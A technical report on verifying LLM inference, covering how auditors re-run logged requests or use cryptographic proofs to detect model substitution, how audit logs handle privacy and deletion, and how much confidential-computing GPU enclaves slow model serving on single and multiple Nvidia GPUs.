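A tamper-evident log shows that nobody changed an entry, but not that the provider ran the model it claims. An auditor can test this by re-running a sample of the logged requests, but only if the log contains the exact input and output tokens, the model version, the sampling settings and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). Recording these takes almost no more storage than logging the full text alone.

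When the seed is fixed, an honest provider has little choice in which tokens it produces. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a provider's tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model. The tokens serve as evidence, so the provider needs no extra time or storage.

The two runs will not always match, because of the rounding differences described earlier, and one changed token can change every token after it. To keep one mismatch from affecting later checks, the auditor can feed in the logged reply and check each token given the logged tokens before it. This also makes the audit faster, because the GPU can process the whole reply at once, as in prefill. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), prefill typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens a second as decode.

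Re-checking 1% of replies would therefore take 0.1% to 0.3% of the original decode time, plus 1% of the prefill time. This estimate is too low for agents if the provider reused the KV cache between calls, because an auditor who picks one late call has to process the whole conversation from the start. Checking the entire task in one pass avoids most of the repetition.

The auditor can check a small sample. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one substituted reply. The provider should anchor the log before the auditor chooses which replies to check, so that it can't prepare correct records for only those replies.

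Some audits may need an exact match. Wang and colleagues note that GPU software that gives the same result in any batch usually adds substantial overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it, by checking tokens after the model generates them and going back when they differ.

Access is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that re-running requires the weights, the unencrypted conversation and the seed, and that customers of a closed model have none of these in full. A regulator or contracted auditor would need all three, and the provider would have to keep every retired model for as long as it keeps that model's logs.

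### Proofs instead of re-runs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets outsiders check a reply without having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights, and later proves that the committed model produced the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could reveal when a routing service has secretly substituted another model.

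Proving a model's output takes far longer than re-running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, so proving 1% of replies would add 41% to 50% to the computing time, whereas re-running them would add about 1% or less. The proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, takes 19 seconds to check and fills 135 MiB, more than 8,000 times the size of the tokens. It also leaks information about the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are public.

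Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 MB. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

Proving is slow, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, using a kind of whole-number arithmetic for which AI chips have little dedicated hardware. The provider also has to serve a whole-number version of the model. In Solberg's tests, that version and the original had the same most likely next token in 86% of positions.

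Proving only part of the work takes less time. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary user and demands proofs only for its own requests. Song's system proves random samples of the computation, but with its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a 7-billion-weight model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof, and later reveals selected values. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its commitments add 1% to the time of a 10-second inference.

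### Privacy and retention

A log that an auditor can re-run contains everything users typed and everything the agent read, which may include medical records, passwords and private files. The operator must protect the log for as long as the law or a contract requires.

Nakrani's software can store a document's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, instead of the document. An auditor can use the hash to prove which version the agent used, but can't re-run a model on it. Hashing also gives little protection to short, predictable data. Anyone who has the hash of a phone number can find the number by hashing every possible one.

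Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each log entry with a separate key, so an operator can show an investigator individual entries without revealing the rest. But all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, so a court that obtains that key can read the whole batch.

The same arrangement complicates deletion. If a user asks the operator to erase one entry, deleting that entry's key doesn't make it unreadable, because the operator can derive the key again from the batch key. The operator has to re-encrypt the other 99 entries under a new batch key and then destroy the old one. The fingerprints stay on the blockchain, and the tool names and times stay readable in the log. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether that counts as erasure under the EU's data protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

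## Running a model in a secure enclave on one GPU

When a model fits on one GPU, running it in a secure enclave barely slows the arithmetic. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between the CPU and the GPU. A provider may lose only about 1% of its throughput if its serving software is well adapted to the enclave, but the loss with standard software is often 10% to 40%, and it exceeded 50% in a few tests.

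### How a confidential virtual machine drives a GPU

The enclave spans the processor and the GPU. The serving software runs on the processor in a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the server's operator never sees. The GPU runs in confidential mode and works only for that virtual machine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how the two parts communicate when the GPU is an H100, from Hopper, Nvidia's first GPU generation with a confidential mode. Much of Nvidia's software is closed-source, so they modified the open parts of the driver and intercepted calls to the rest.

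At startup, the GPU verifies its own firmware, and the driver and GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for each channel and direction. These include 32 keys for the H100's copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. The customer can then check the attestation reports for both chips. This check took 1.16 seconds in a test by Schambach and colleagues, with the checking service on the same machine. It normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

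On an ordinary server, the GPU reads data directly from the processor's memory. It can't read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the data has to pass through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the operator can also read:

1. The processor encrypts the data in private memory and attaches a tag that reveals any alteration.
2. It copies the encrypted data into the bounce buffer.
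3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, checks the tag and decrypts the data into protected GPU memory.

Results return by the same route in reverse.

Commands to the GPU also need protection. A kernel submission tells the GPU which code to run, on which data and with what settings, and an operator who could read or change these details could spy on the model or sabotage it. Gu and colleagues could not observe this part of the software, but they infer that the CPU encrypts each command and leaves it in shared memory, where a security processor on the GPU fetches, checks and decrypts it. Asad and Grunseid instead describe an encrypted channel to the GPU's system processor, a different unit on the chip. The delay they measured is the same whichever unit handles the commands.

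Data inside an H100 is unencrypted. A firewall keeps the operator out of the protected memory and hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. When Gu and colleagues read every register address from the host, 7.94% returned a value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 and B300, the generation after Hopper, encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell adds memory encryption. Yin and Wang treat the B300's memory as protected only by a firewall, but they rely on work by Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, a Hopper GPU.

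The encryption between the chips also doesn't hide everything. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted headers in one of the command queues and showed that the time a transfer takes can be a clue to its size. They recommend encrypting the headers and disguising the timing, which would probably add more overhead.

### Normal arithmetic and a slow link

Yin and Wang tested the GPU and the link separately on a B300:

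| Test | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | 0.998 |
| 96,000 multiplications in a row | 7,029 ms | 7,038 ms | 0.999 |
| Accessing GPU memory | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | 0.91 |
| Copying to the GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 0.20 |
| Copying from the GPU | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 0.21 |

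Arithmetic runs at normal speed because the weights and intermediate results are already on the GPU, where the calculation needs no encryption. The 9% drop in the memory test is harder to explain, and it could matter because decode is mostly reading memory. But the same GPU decoded within 1% of its normal speed when Yin and Wang used the same simple scheduling in both modes, so the drop seems to have little effect on real serving.

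Copying slows to about a fifth of its normal speed, and the limit is similar on other GPUs. Yin and Wang also measured 10 to 12 GB a second on an H200 and an RTX Pro 6000. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB a second on a B200, with encryption taking up 77% of one processor core. Using more threads didn't help, because the software encrypted data for each GPU on only one core at a time. In its operations guide, NVIDIA recommends a recent version of the encryption library OpenSSL, which makes better use of the processor's vector instructions.

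Ordinary decode moves so little data that this limit hardly affects it. The new tokens for 128 users take up about 512 bytes and would cross the link in less than a tenth of a microsecond even at the lower speed. The slowdown in decode comes from the fixed delay of each exchange. On the B300, copying 32 bytes back from the GPU took 40 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 17 in normal mode.

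### The delay for each kernel submission

Asad and Grunseid used a small test program that bypassed the serving software to measure the delay for commands. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes.

If the GPU has to wait for every submission, the delays add up:

added time per decode step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

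If a normal step takes *T* and the added time is *D*, throughput falls by a fraction *D*/(*T* + *D*). The number of submissions depends on the model and the software, and barely on the number of users in the batch. Larger batches therefore lengthen *T* but hardly change *D*, so the percentage loss shrinks.

But the GPU doesn't always have to wait. The processor can submit work ahead of time, and the GPU takes each kernel from a queue. If kernels typically run for 50 microseconds, a processor that needs 16 microseconds per submission can keep the queue full. If they run for only 5 microseconds, the queue empties and the GPU is idle until the next command arrives. The rule therefore applies best to small models and small batches, whose kernels are short.

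Asad and Grunseid checked the rule by serving a 9-billion-weight model with vLLM on one B200. Output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. With eight requests in the batch, each step produced eight tokens, so the step times were:

- normal mode: 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms
- confidential mode: 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms

The difference is 2.28 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 185 submissions. It makes each step 50% longer and reduces throughput by 33%. Asad and Grunseid project that the added time would fall to about 15% of a step at production batch sizes.

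The result fits the rule but only weakly confirms it, because Asad and Grunseid derived the figure of 185 from the slowdown itself. They say it matches how vLLM divides up a step, but they don't report a separate count. They call 12 microseconds a floor, and their test program showed larger delays when it simulated a whole decode step. Its 181 submissions added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. On a machine set up with eight confidential GPUs, the time for each submission rose to about 31 microseconds.

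### Replacing many submissions with one

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU work that the processor can start with a single submission. Serving software already uses CUDA graphs in normal mode, where they save a little time. In confidential mode they save much more, as the simulated decode step shows:

| Simulated decode step | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate submissions | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
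| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

Recording the step saved 59% in confidential mode but only 5% in normal mode, because there the processor submitted work faster than the GPU could finish it.

Real serving software benefits less because it can't always record a whole step. Attention is harder to record in advance because the work varies with the length of each conversation. In the vLLM test, the software recorded the work between attention layers as separate graphs and had to start each piece individually. Even so, turning the graphs off made confidential serving about nine times slower, at 127 tokens a second instead of 1,179.

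In a test with SGLang, another open-source serving program, little delay remained when graphs covered all of decode. Asad and Grunseid chose a 120-billion-weight model whose design prevents SGLang from overlapping one step with the next, so such overlap couldn't affect the comparison.

| Requests in progress | TPOT, normal mode | Added in confidential mode | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
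| 16 | 12.36 ms | 0.33 ms | 2.8% |
| 32 | 15.88 ms | 0.35 ms | 2.4% |
| 64 | 21.81 ms | 0.36 ms | 1.7% |

The added time stays almost constant as the step gets longer, as the rule predicts for a fixed number of exchanges. Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining 0.35 milliseconds to a single encryption setup, but one setup takes only about 11 microseconds, so 0.35 milliseconds would correspond to about 30 submissions.

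### When copies stop overlapping with computation

Serving software usually prepares the next decode step while the GPU is working on the current one. It starts copying the new tokens to the CPU but doesn't wait for the copy to finish. The GPU can start the next step immediately because it already has those tokens in memory.

In confidential mode, the program has to wait for a copy even if the copy was requested as asynchronous. The blocked thread can't prepare the next step, so the GPU runs out of work. Starting several copies at once doesn't help. When Yin and Wang spread 32-byte copies over 16 queues on the B300, each copy took 39 microseconds, compared with 40 with one queue.

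This can be expensive even for a small model on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid served an 8-billion-weight model with the standard version of SGLang:

| Requests in progress | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 tokens/s | 2,513 tokens/s | 34% |
| 32 | 6,931 tokens/s | 4,534 tokens/s | 35% |
| 64 | 11,137 tokens/s | 6,805 tokens/s | 39% |

A larger batch didn't reduce the loss. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and time per output token (TPOT) rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Some of the delay may come from submitting work to the GPU, because the paper in one place describes the single-GPU runs as using CUDA graphs, but in another describes this test as running without them.

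Confidential mode raised the GPU's energy use per token by 29%, from about 0.062 joules to 0.080, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that it doesn't increase energy use. The partly idle GPU drew less power, 543 watts instead of 687, but its output fell by a larger percentage.

The fix is to move the waiting to a separate worker thread so the main thread can keep preparing the next step. Asad and Grunseid did this and made two smaller changes. They stopped the software from requesting a type of fast-transfer memory that confidential virtual machines on their system don't support, and they replaced the unreliable GPU timers described earlier. With these patches, a 72-billion-weight model lost between −0.2% and 0.6% with up to 32 requests in progress. Across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest was 6.5%.

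The drop from 34–39% to under 1% overstates what the patches did, because the patched model was nine times larger. A larger model generally takes longer per step, so the same delay is a smaller share of the step. In a fairer comparison, on a single GPU, the worker thread reduced TPOT from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which Asad and Grunseid report as matching normal mode. They don't name the model, but the times are close to those of the 8-billion-weight model. So the patches do seem to remove most of the loss.

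As of June 2026, the standard versions of the main serving programs did not include the worker thread, so a provider that installs one of them and turns on confidential mode can expect the larger loss.

### What slows vLLM on a B300

Yin and Wang studied lost overlap in vLLM. In their main tests on a B300, throughput fell by 13% to 14% for two dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It fell by 25% and 28% for two mixture-of-experts models, which exchange small pieces of data with the CPU more often. They summarise the range as 13% to 27%.

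That range leaves out their worst single-GPU results. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran 1.56 to 1.69 times slower in confidential mode when given long prompts. A version of GLM-4.7 Flash ran 1.30 to 2.42 times slower, depending on the load. The largest slowdown, a 59% loss of throughput, occurred when the GPU served one request at a time with speculative decoding.

To find the cause, Yin and Wang recorded vLLM's activity while it served a 27-billion-weight model to 128 users. TPOT rose from 21.5 milliseconds in normal mode to 30.2 in confidential mode. Nearly all of the increase came from an operation that vLLM performed six times per step, in which it set aside new memory and copied a small table of indices from it to the GPU. Each operation took 32 microseconds in normal mode and 1,389 in confidential mode, 44 times as long. Copies from memory that vLLM had already set aside took only 1.2 times as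 long in confidential mode.

Turning off asynchronous scheduling, the feature compared earlier, which overlaps one step with the next, helped. It normally saves about 3 milliseconds per step, but in confidential mode it adds about 4, because the copies still have to take turns and the software spends extra time managing them. Reusing the same memory didn't help, combining two of the copies saved only 1 millisecond per token, and three other code changes had little effect.

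Yin and Wang estimate that setting up each copy takes about 330 microseconds, but they inferred this from timings on the processor and could not trace the transfers. Most of the 1,389 microseconds was probably spent waiting for other transfers, since changing the schedule removed the delay and reusing memory did not.

Turning off the feature recovered 57% of the lost throughput for the 27-billion-weight model. The remaining loss was the 9% described earlier, which compares each mode at its faster setting. For one of the mixture-of-experts models, the same change raised output from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens a second. That was still 19% below the 5,282 tokens a second the model reached in normal mode with the feature on. Yin and Wang put the remaining overhead at about 5%, but they compare the two modes with the feature off in both.

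They also tried moving the wait to a worker thread, as Asad and Grunseid did:

| Requests in progress | Confidential, standard | Confidential, worker thread | Normal, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 tokens/s | 3,942 tokens/s | 4,653 tokens/s |
| 512 | 5,026 tokens/s | 5,518 tokens/s | 6,020 tokens/s |

With 512 requests, the patched system reached 92% of normal throughput. Yin and Wang incorrectly describe this as recovering up to 92% of the gap between confidential and normal throughput. The patch closed about half of that gap at 512 requests and 31% at 128. On an H200, the same approach raised confidential throughput by 6% to 7%.

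### Why the two studies give different numbers

The two studies differ in nearly everything that affects the overhead:

| | Asad and Grunseid | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | B200 | B300 |
| Software | vLLM and SGLang | vLLM |
| Model in the unpatched tests | 8 or 9 billion weights | 26 to 35 billion weights |
| Requests in progress | 8 in vLLM, 16 to 64 in SGLang | Mostly 128, up to 512 |
| What they timed most closely | Submissions from a bare test program | Copies made by vLLM |
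| Loss with standard software | 33% to 39% | 13% to 28% |

Small models and small batches have short steps, so it makes sense that Asad and Grunseid found larger losses with standard software. Their patched results are also better than Yin and Wang's, but Yin and Wang changed SGLang rather than vLLM and tested a much larger model.

The studies disagree more seriously about what slows vLLM. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown to kernel submissions. Yin and Wang rule out submissions as the main cause on the B300, because running without CUDA graphs slowed both modes equally. Their scheduling test supports this. After they turned off asynchronous scheduling, only 0.36 milliseconds of delay remained, but more than 2 milliseconds would have remained if about 185 submissions had each made the GPU wait 12 microseconds.

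Each finding could be right for its own test. With a 27-billion-weight model and 128 users, a step takes over 20 milliseconds, so the processor has time to submit work before the GPU needs it. A step takes 4.5 milliseconds with a 9-billion-weight model and eight users, which leaves less computation to hide the delay. But vLLM's asynchronous scheduling could also have slowed the smaller test. Asad and Grunseid cite the same vLLM result as an example of lost overlap. Repeating the smaller test with asynchronous scheduling off, and counting the submissions, would show how much each cause contributes.

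The studies' results are much closer once overlap is removed. The added time per step was 0.33 to 0.36 milliseconds in SGLang on the B200 and 0.36 milliseconds in vLLM on the B300. These were single runs with different models, so some of the agreement may be chance, but it suggests that the unavoidable delay on one GPU is well under a millisecond per step.

### Nvidia's own figures

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports the company's own measurements on the B300. Nvidia ran a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights on a patched version of SGLang, with 4 to 256 requests in progress at once. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192.

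Nvidia advertises confidential computing at 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 throughput results reach that level. Nvidia also lists time to first token among the delays it measured, but the published results leave it out. Nvidia must have used several GPUs for these tests, because at one byte per weight the model needs about 397 GB, more than a B300's memory can hold. The losses probably include some overhead from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs.

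Nvidia attributes overhead during inference to slower submissions, which it says are often the larger cause, and to the reduced speed of the link. This supports Asad and Grunseid's emphasis on submissions. But Nvidia's list of patches also includes a worker thread for copying tokens, which addresses lost overlap.

### Earlier results on Hopper GPUs

The belief that confidential mode has little overhead comes from tests on the previous generation of GPUs. Zhu, Yin and colleagues reported an overhead below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for the largest model in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Several of them worked for Phala, which later ran the B300 tests.

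Their results for one request at a time again show a roughly fixed delay:

| GPU | Model size | Normal time per token | Added time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 billion weights | 7.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 6.8% |
| H100 | 14 billion weights | 14.3 ms | 0.7 ms | 4.6% |
| H200 | 8 billion weights | 7.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 8.8% |
| H200 | 14 billion weights | 13.7 ms | 0.9 ms | 6.2% |

The larger model takes nearly twice as long over each token, so a similar delay causes a smaller percentage loss.

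For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the H100 showed no measurable loss, but it produced only about 2.5 tokens a second, or one every 400 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues had compressed the weights to four bits each, or about 35 GB, which the GPU can read from memory in about 9 milliseconds. Something in the software must have made the model far slower than the hardware required, and a 1-millisecond delay is negligible in a 400-millisecond step. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned 70-billion-weight model would perform.

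Later tests on Hopper GPUs found larger losses. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 11% on an H200 with standard settings in a newer version of vLLM, and the rented H100 described earlier lost 13% to 17% at saturation. Schambach and colleagues measured the loss of 35% to 63% described earlier, also on an H200, using an 8-billion-weight model from the family Zhu and colleagues had used. They ran it with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's optimised serving software, and stored each weight in one byte, both of which shorten normal steps. The losses were generally largest for the smallest batches, which also have the shortest steps.

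### Why a faster GPU can lose a larger share

A faster GPU shortens the computation but not the encrypted exchanges with the CPU, as in the KV-cache test described earlier. If those exchanges add 2 milliseconds to every decode step, a GPU that normally takes 20 milliseconds per step would lose 9% of its throughput. A GPU four times as fast, which takes 5 milliseconds per step, would lose 29%.

Yin and Wang saw this pattern when they moved from the RTX Pro 6000 to the much faster B300. The loss for the same kind of workload rose from about 10% to about 26%. The comparison isn't exact, because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. The scheduling feature made almost no difference on an H200 in confidential mode but reduced throughput on the B300.

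A provider still gains from buying the faster GPU. In confidential mode, the B300 produced 1.55 to 3.80 times as many tokens a second as the RTX Pro 6000 in similar tests. But providers can't apply the overhead measured on an old GPU to a new one, and software improvements that shorten normal steps can also raise the percentage loss.

Future hardware could shorten the exchanges themselves. With trusted I/O, the confidential virtual machine verifies the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly, so data would no longer need to pass through a bounce buffer. Circuits at each end of the link encrypt the traffic. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are working on this, and Linux gained initial support in February 2026. But according to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's driver still supported only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs at that stage.

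## Secure enclaves across several GPUs and during data movement

When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode also encrypts the results they exchange. On Nvidia's B200, a well-configured server lost about 1% to 5% of its throughput in most tests with ordinary requests, and up to 15% when replies were short or prompts were long. Bulk transfers between the CPU and the GPU slow down more. Restoring a saved conversation can more than double the wait for the first token, and a server that keeps swapping models can lose 30% to 40% of its throughput.

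### What the GPUs send each other

A model needs several GPUs when its weights and its users' KV caches don't fit in one GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-397B, the 397 GB model Nvidia also used in its measurements, on B200s with 183 GB of usable memory each, so the weights alone need three GPUs. Providers also add GPUs for speed, because each GPU then reads fewer weights per token.

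Traffic between GPUs depends on how the provider divides the work. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs have to add up their partial results at every layer before they can continue, an exchange called an all-reduce. Suppose a layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. Each all-reduce combines about 260 kilobytes in a decode step with 32 users, but 8.4 megabytes during prefill, when the GPUs process the prompt, if the prompt has 1,024 tokens. Prefill speed therefore depends more on the bandwidth of the links, and decode speed more on the delay of each message.

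*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ring all-reduce, a common method for summing results across GPUs. Each of *N* GPUs divides its results into *N* pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After *N* − 1 steps, each GPU holds the total for one piece, and another *N* − 1 steps carry the totals around the ring. In an enclave, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives at each step. If each GPU starts with *S* bytes, together they send 2(*N* − 1)*S* bytes, so eight GPUs encrypt about 2.3 times as much as four. The serving software in the B200 tests has its own all-reduce, which may take a different number of steps.

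Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. Each GPU stores different experts, so the GPUs use an all-to-all exchange to send the numbers representing each token to its experts and return the results.

In data parallelism, each GPU serves different users, and GPUs that hold complete copies of the model don't need to exchange data. A provider can also combine the two methods, so that each GPU computes attention for its own users but shares the experts with the others.

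Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so results cross a link between GPUs only where one block ends and the next begins. Asad and Grunseid expect encryption to add essentially no overhead there, but they didn't test it.

### How much encryption slows the links

Encryption between four B200 GPUs reduced bandwidth by 11% to 12% for copies made by the copy engines and by 18% for copies made by the GPUs' computing cores. It increased the time for a small write from one GPU to another from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

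Asad and Grunseid list a 10% loss for operations that involve all the GPUs at once, but the speeds in the same table imply larger losses. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB a second (16%), and all-to-all fell from 149 to 130 GB a second (13%).

Even with encryption, the links between GPUs are much faster than the link to the processor. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB a second between two B300s in a confidential virtual machine, about 45 times as fast as the processor could send data to a GPU. Data moves between the GPUs without passing through a bounce buffer. They didn't repeat the test in normal mode, so their result doesn't show how much encryption reduced the bandwidth.

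Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which the switch between the GPUs delivers one message to all of them. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method.

Encryption can add far more time when data moves in small messages. When Lee and colleagues trained models on four GPUs, encryption made each round of training take 8.7 times as long on average, and about 42 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown for that model to a factor of three. But training on eight B200s took only 11% to 24% longer in tests by Asad and Grunseid, so the larger ratios are a poor guide to that hardware.

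### Four GPUs or eight

The most carefully repeated serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, of which it uses 6 billion for each token. Asad and Grunseid ran it with tensor parallelism, 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token replies and 32 requests in progress. These are medians of five runs:

| GPUs | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
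| Four | 2,458 tokens/s | 2,420 tokens/s | 1.5% |
| Eight, first session | 2,586 tokens/s | 2,493 tokens/s | 3.6% |
| Eight, second session | 2,582 tokens/s | 2,510 tokens/s | 2.8% |

They attribute the smaller loss on four GPUs to the smaller volume of encrypted traffic, which is consistent with the ring arithmetic. But the difference from eight GPUs is about as large as the variation between runs, and with 256-token replies, four GPUs lost 15%, slightly more than eight did. These results do not yet show that halving the number of GPUs halves the overhead.

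Throughput is a better reason to use four GPUs. In confidential mode, four GPUs produced about 96% as many tokens as eight. Two groups of four, with 32 requests each, would therefore produce about 4,840 tokens a second, whereas one group of eight with 64 requests produced 3,943. That 23% gain is much larger than the overhead of encryption. However, each group has to store its own copy of the weights, which leaves less memory for KV caches.

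The loss on eight GPUs also grew with the load. In single runs, it was within the noise for up to eight requests in progress, 3.4% for 16, and 5.4% for both 64 and 128. Asad and Grunseid attribute this growth to traffic between the GPUs taking up a larger share of each step as the batch grows.

With one request in progress, confidential mode was 2% faster than normal mode, which is probably noise. The lack of a slowdown is surprising, given how much encryption delays small writes. If the model has 60 layers with two all-reduces each, an extra 11 microseconds per all-reduce would add 1.3 milliseconds to every decode step. A normal step took 5.8 milliseconds, so throughput should have fallen by about 18%. The serving software must avoid or hide most of the delay.

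### Short replies and long prompts

Reply length made a bigger difference than the number of GPUs. These single runs on eight GPUs used 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests in progress:

| Reply length | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% | 25 ms |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% | 25 ms |
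| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,372 tokens/s | 7.0% | 30 ms |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% | 9 ms |

The last column is the reply length divided by the throughput. A machine that writes 1,701 tokens a second finishes a 256-token reply every 150 milliseconds on average. At 1,456 tokens a second, it finishes one every 176 milliseconds.

The 1.1% loss for the longest replies is probably too low, because the five-run medians for the same workload showed losses of 2.8% and 3.6%, or 23 and 30 milliseconds per request. With those figures, confidential mode adds roughly 25 milliseconds to each request, however long the reply.

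This supports Asad and Grunseid's explanation that most of the overhead arises during prefill, which happens once per request. A longer reply spreads this overhead over more tokens. Decode adds little overhead because its all-reduces are small and the GPUs spend most of each step reading memory.

However, the lost bandwidth is too small to account for the whole 25 milliseconds. At the measured speeds, encryption makes an all-reduce take about 19% longer. That would reduce throughput by 14.4% only if all-reduces took up about nine-tenths of the machine's time, which is implausible because the model also has to compute. Other delays during prefill, such as slower kernel submissions or the loss of multicast, probably contribute.

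Longer prompts had opposite effects in two further tests, both with 256-token replies and 32 requests in progress. One test ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with tensor parallelism splitting the attention work between pairs of GPUs. The other ran Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, with each GPU computing attention for its own users and all eight sharing the experts.

| Prompt length | Loss with tensor parallelism | Added time per request | Loss without it | Added time per request |
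|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 23 ms | 11.1% | 37 ms |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 41 ms | 8.3% | 34 ms |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 47 ms | 2.2% | 15 ms |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 96 ms | 1.8% | 25 ms |

With tensor parallelism, the added time rises with prompt length because the GPUs have more partial results to encrypt and add up. Without tensor parallelism, lengthening the prompt makes the request take more than four times as long, but the added time shows no upward trend, so the percentage overhead falls. Encrypting traffic to the experts must therefore add little time, since that traffic also grows with the prompt.

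These tests differed in the model and the number of GPUs as well as the type of parallelism, although Asad and Grunseid write that only the parallelism differed. They also turned off two features that they recommend for production. With those features on, MiniMax-M2.7 lost no measurable performance on eight GPUs under tensor parallelism, with 32k-token prompts and 2,048-token replies. A provider that handles long prompts has good reason to try serving without tensor parallelism, but the saving could be smaller than the table suggests.

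### Restoring a saved KV cache

A server that runs short of GPU memory can move an idle conversation's KV cache to CPU memory, for instance while an agent waits for a tool, and copy it back when the conversation resumes. In the B300 test described earlier, each request needed 1.1 GiB of cache, and confidential mode raised TTFT from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

The slower link accounts for only about 84 of the 530 added milliseconds. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, 1.1 GiB takes about 105 milliseconds to cross the encrypted link and 21 to cross the normal one. They attribute the rest of the increase to competition with the small transfers that vLLM makes at every step, because only one copy can run at a time.

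Turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced the time to first token to 413 milliseconds, almost back to normal. The remaining increase is smaller than the slower link alone should cause, so some of the copying probably overlapped with other work.

A provider can also copy less of the cache out of the GPU. By default, vLLM saved far more of it than it later restored. Yin and Wang changed vLLM to save only the blocks that had come up at least twice, which cut the volume copied from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB. On an RTX Pro 6000 in confidential mode, this reduced TTFT from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

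### Loading and swapping models

Before it can serve a model, a server has to copy all the weights to the GPU. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion weights that fill 59 GiB, onto a confidential B300 in several ways:

| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287 s |
| The same loader with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 s |
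| Eight CUDA contexts kept open | 20 s |
| Eight contexts opened before loading begins | 8.4 s |

The default loader spent most of its time in software that prepared and copied the weights one piece after another. It also took 287 seconds on the slower RTX Pro 6000, so the GPU wasn't the bottleneck. Encryption speed wasn't the limit either, since the encrypted link can carry 59 GiB in under 6 seconds at full speed.

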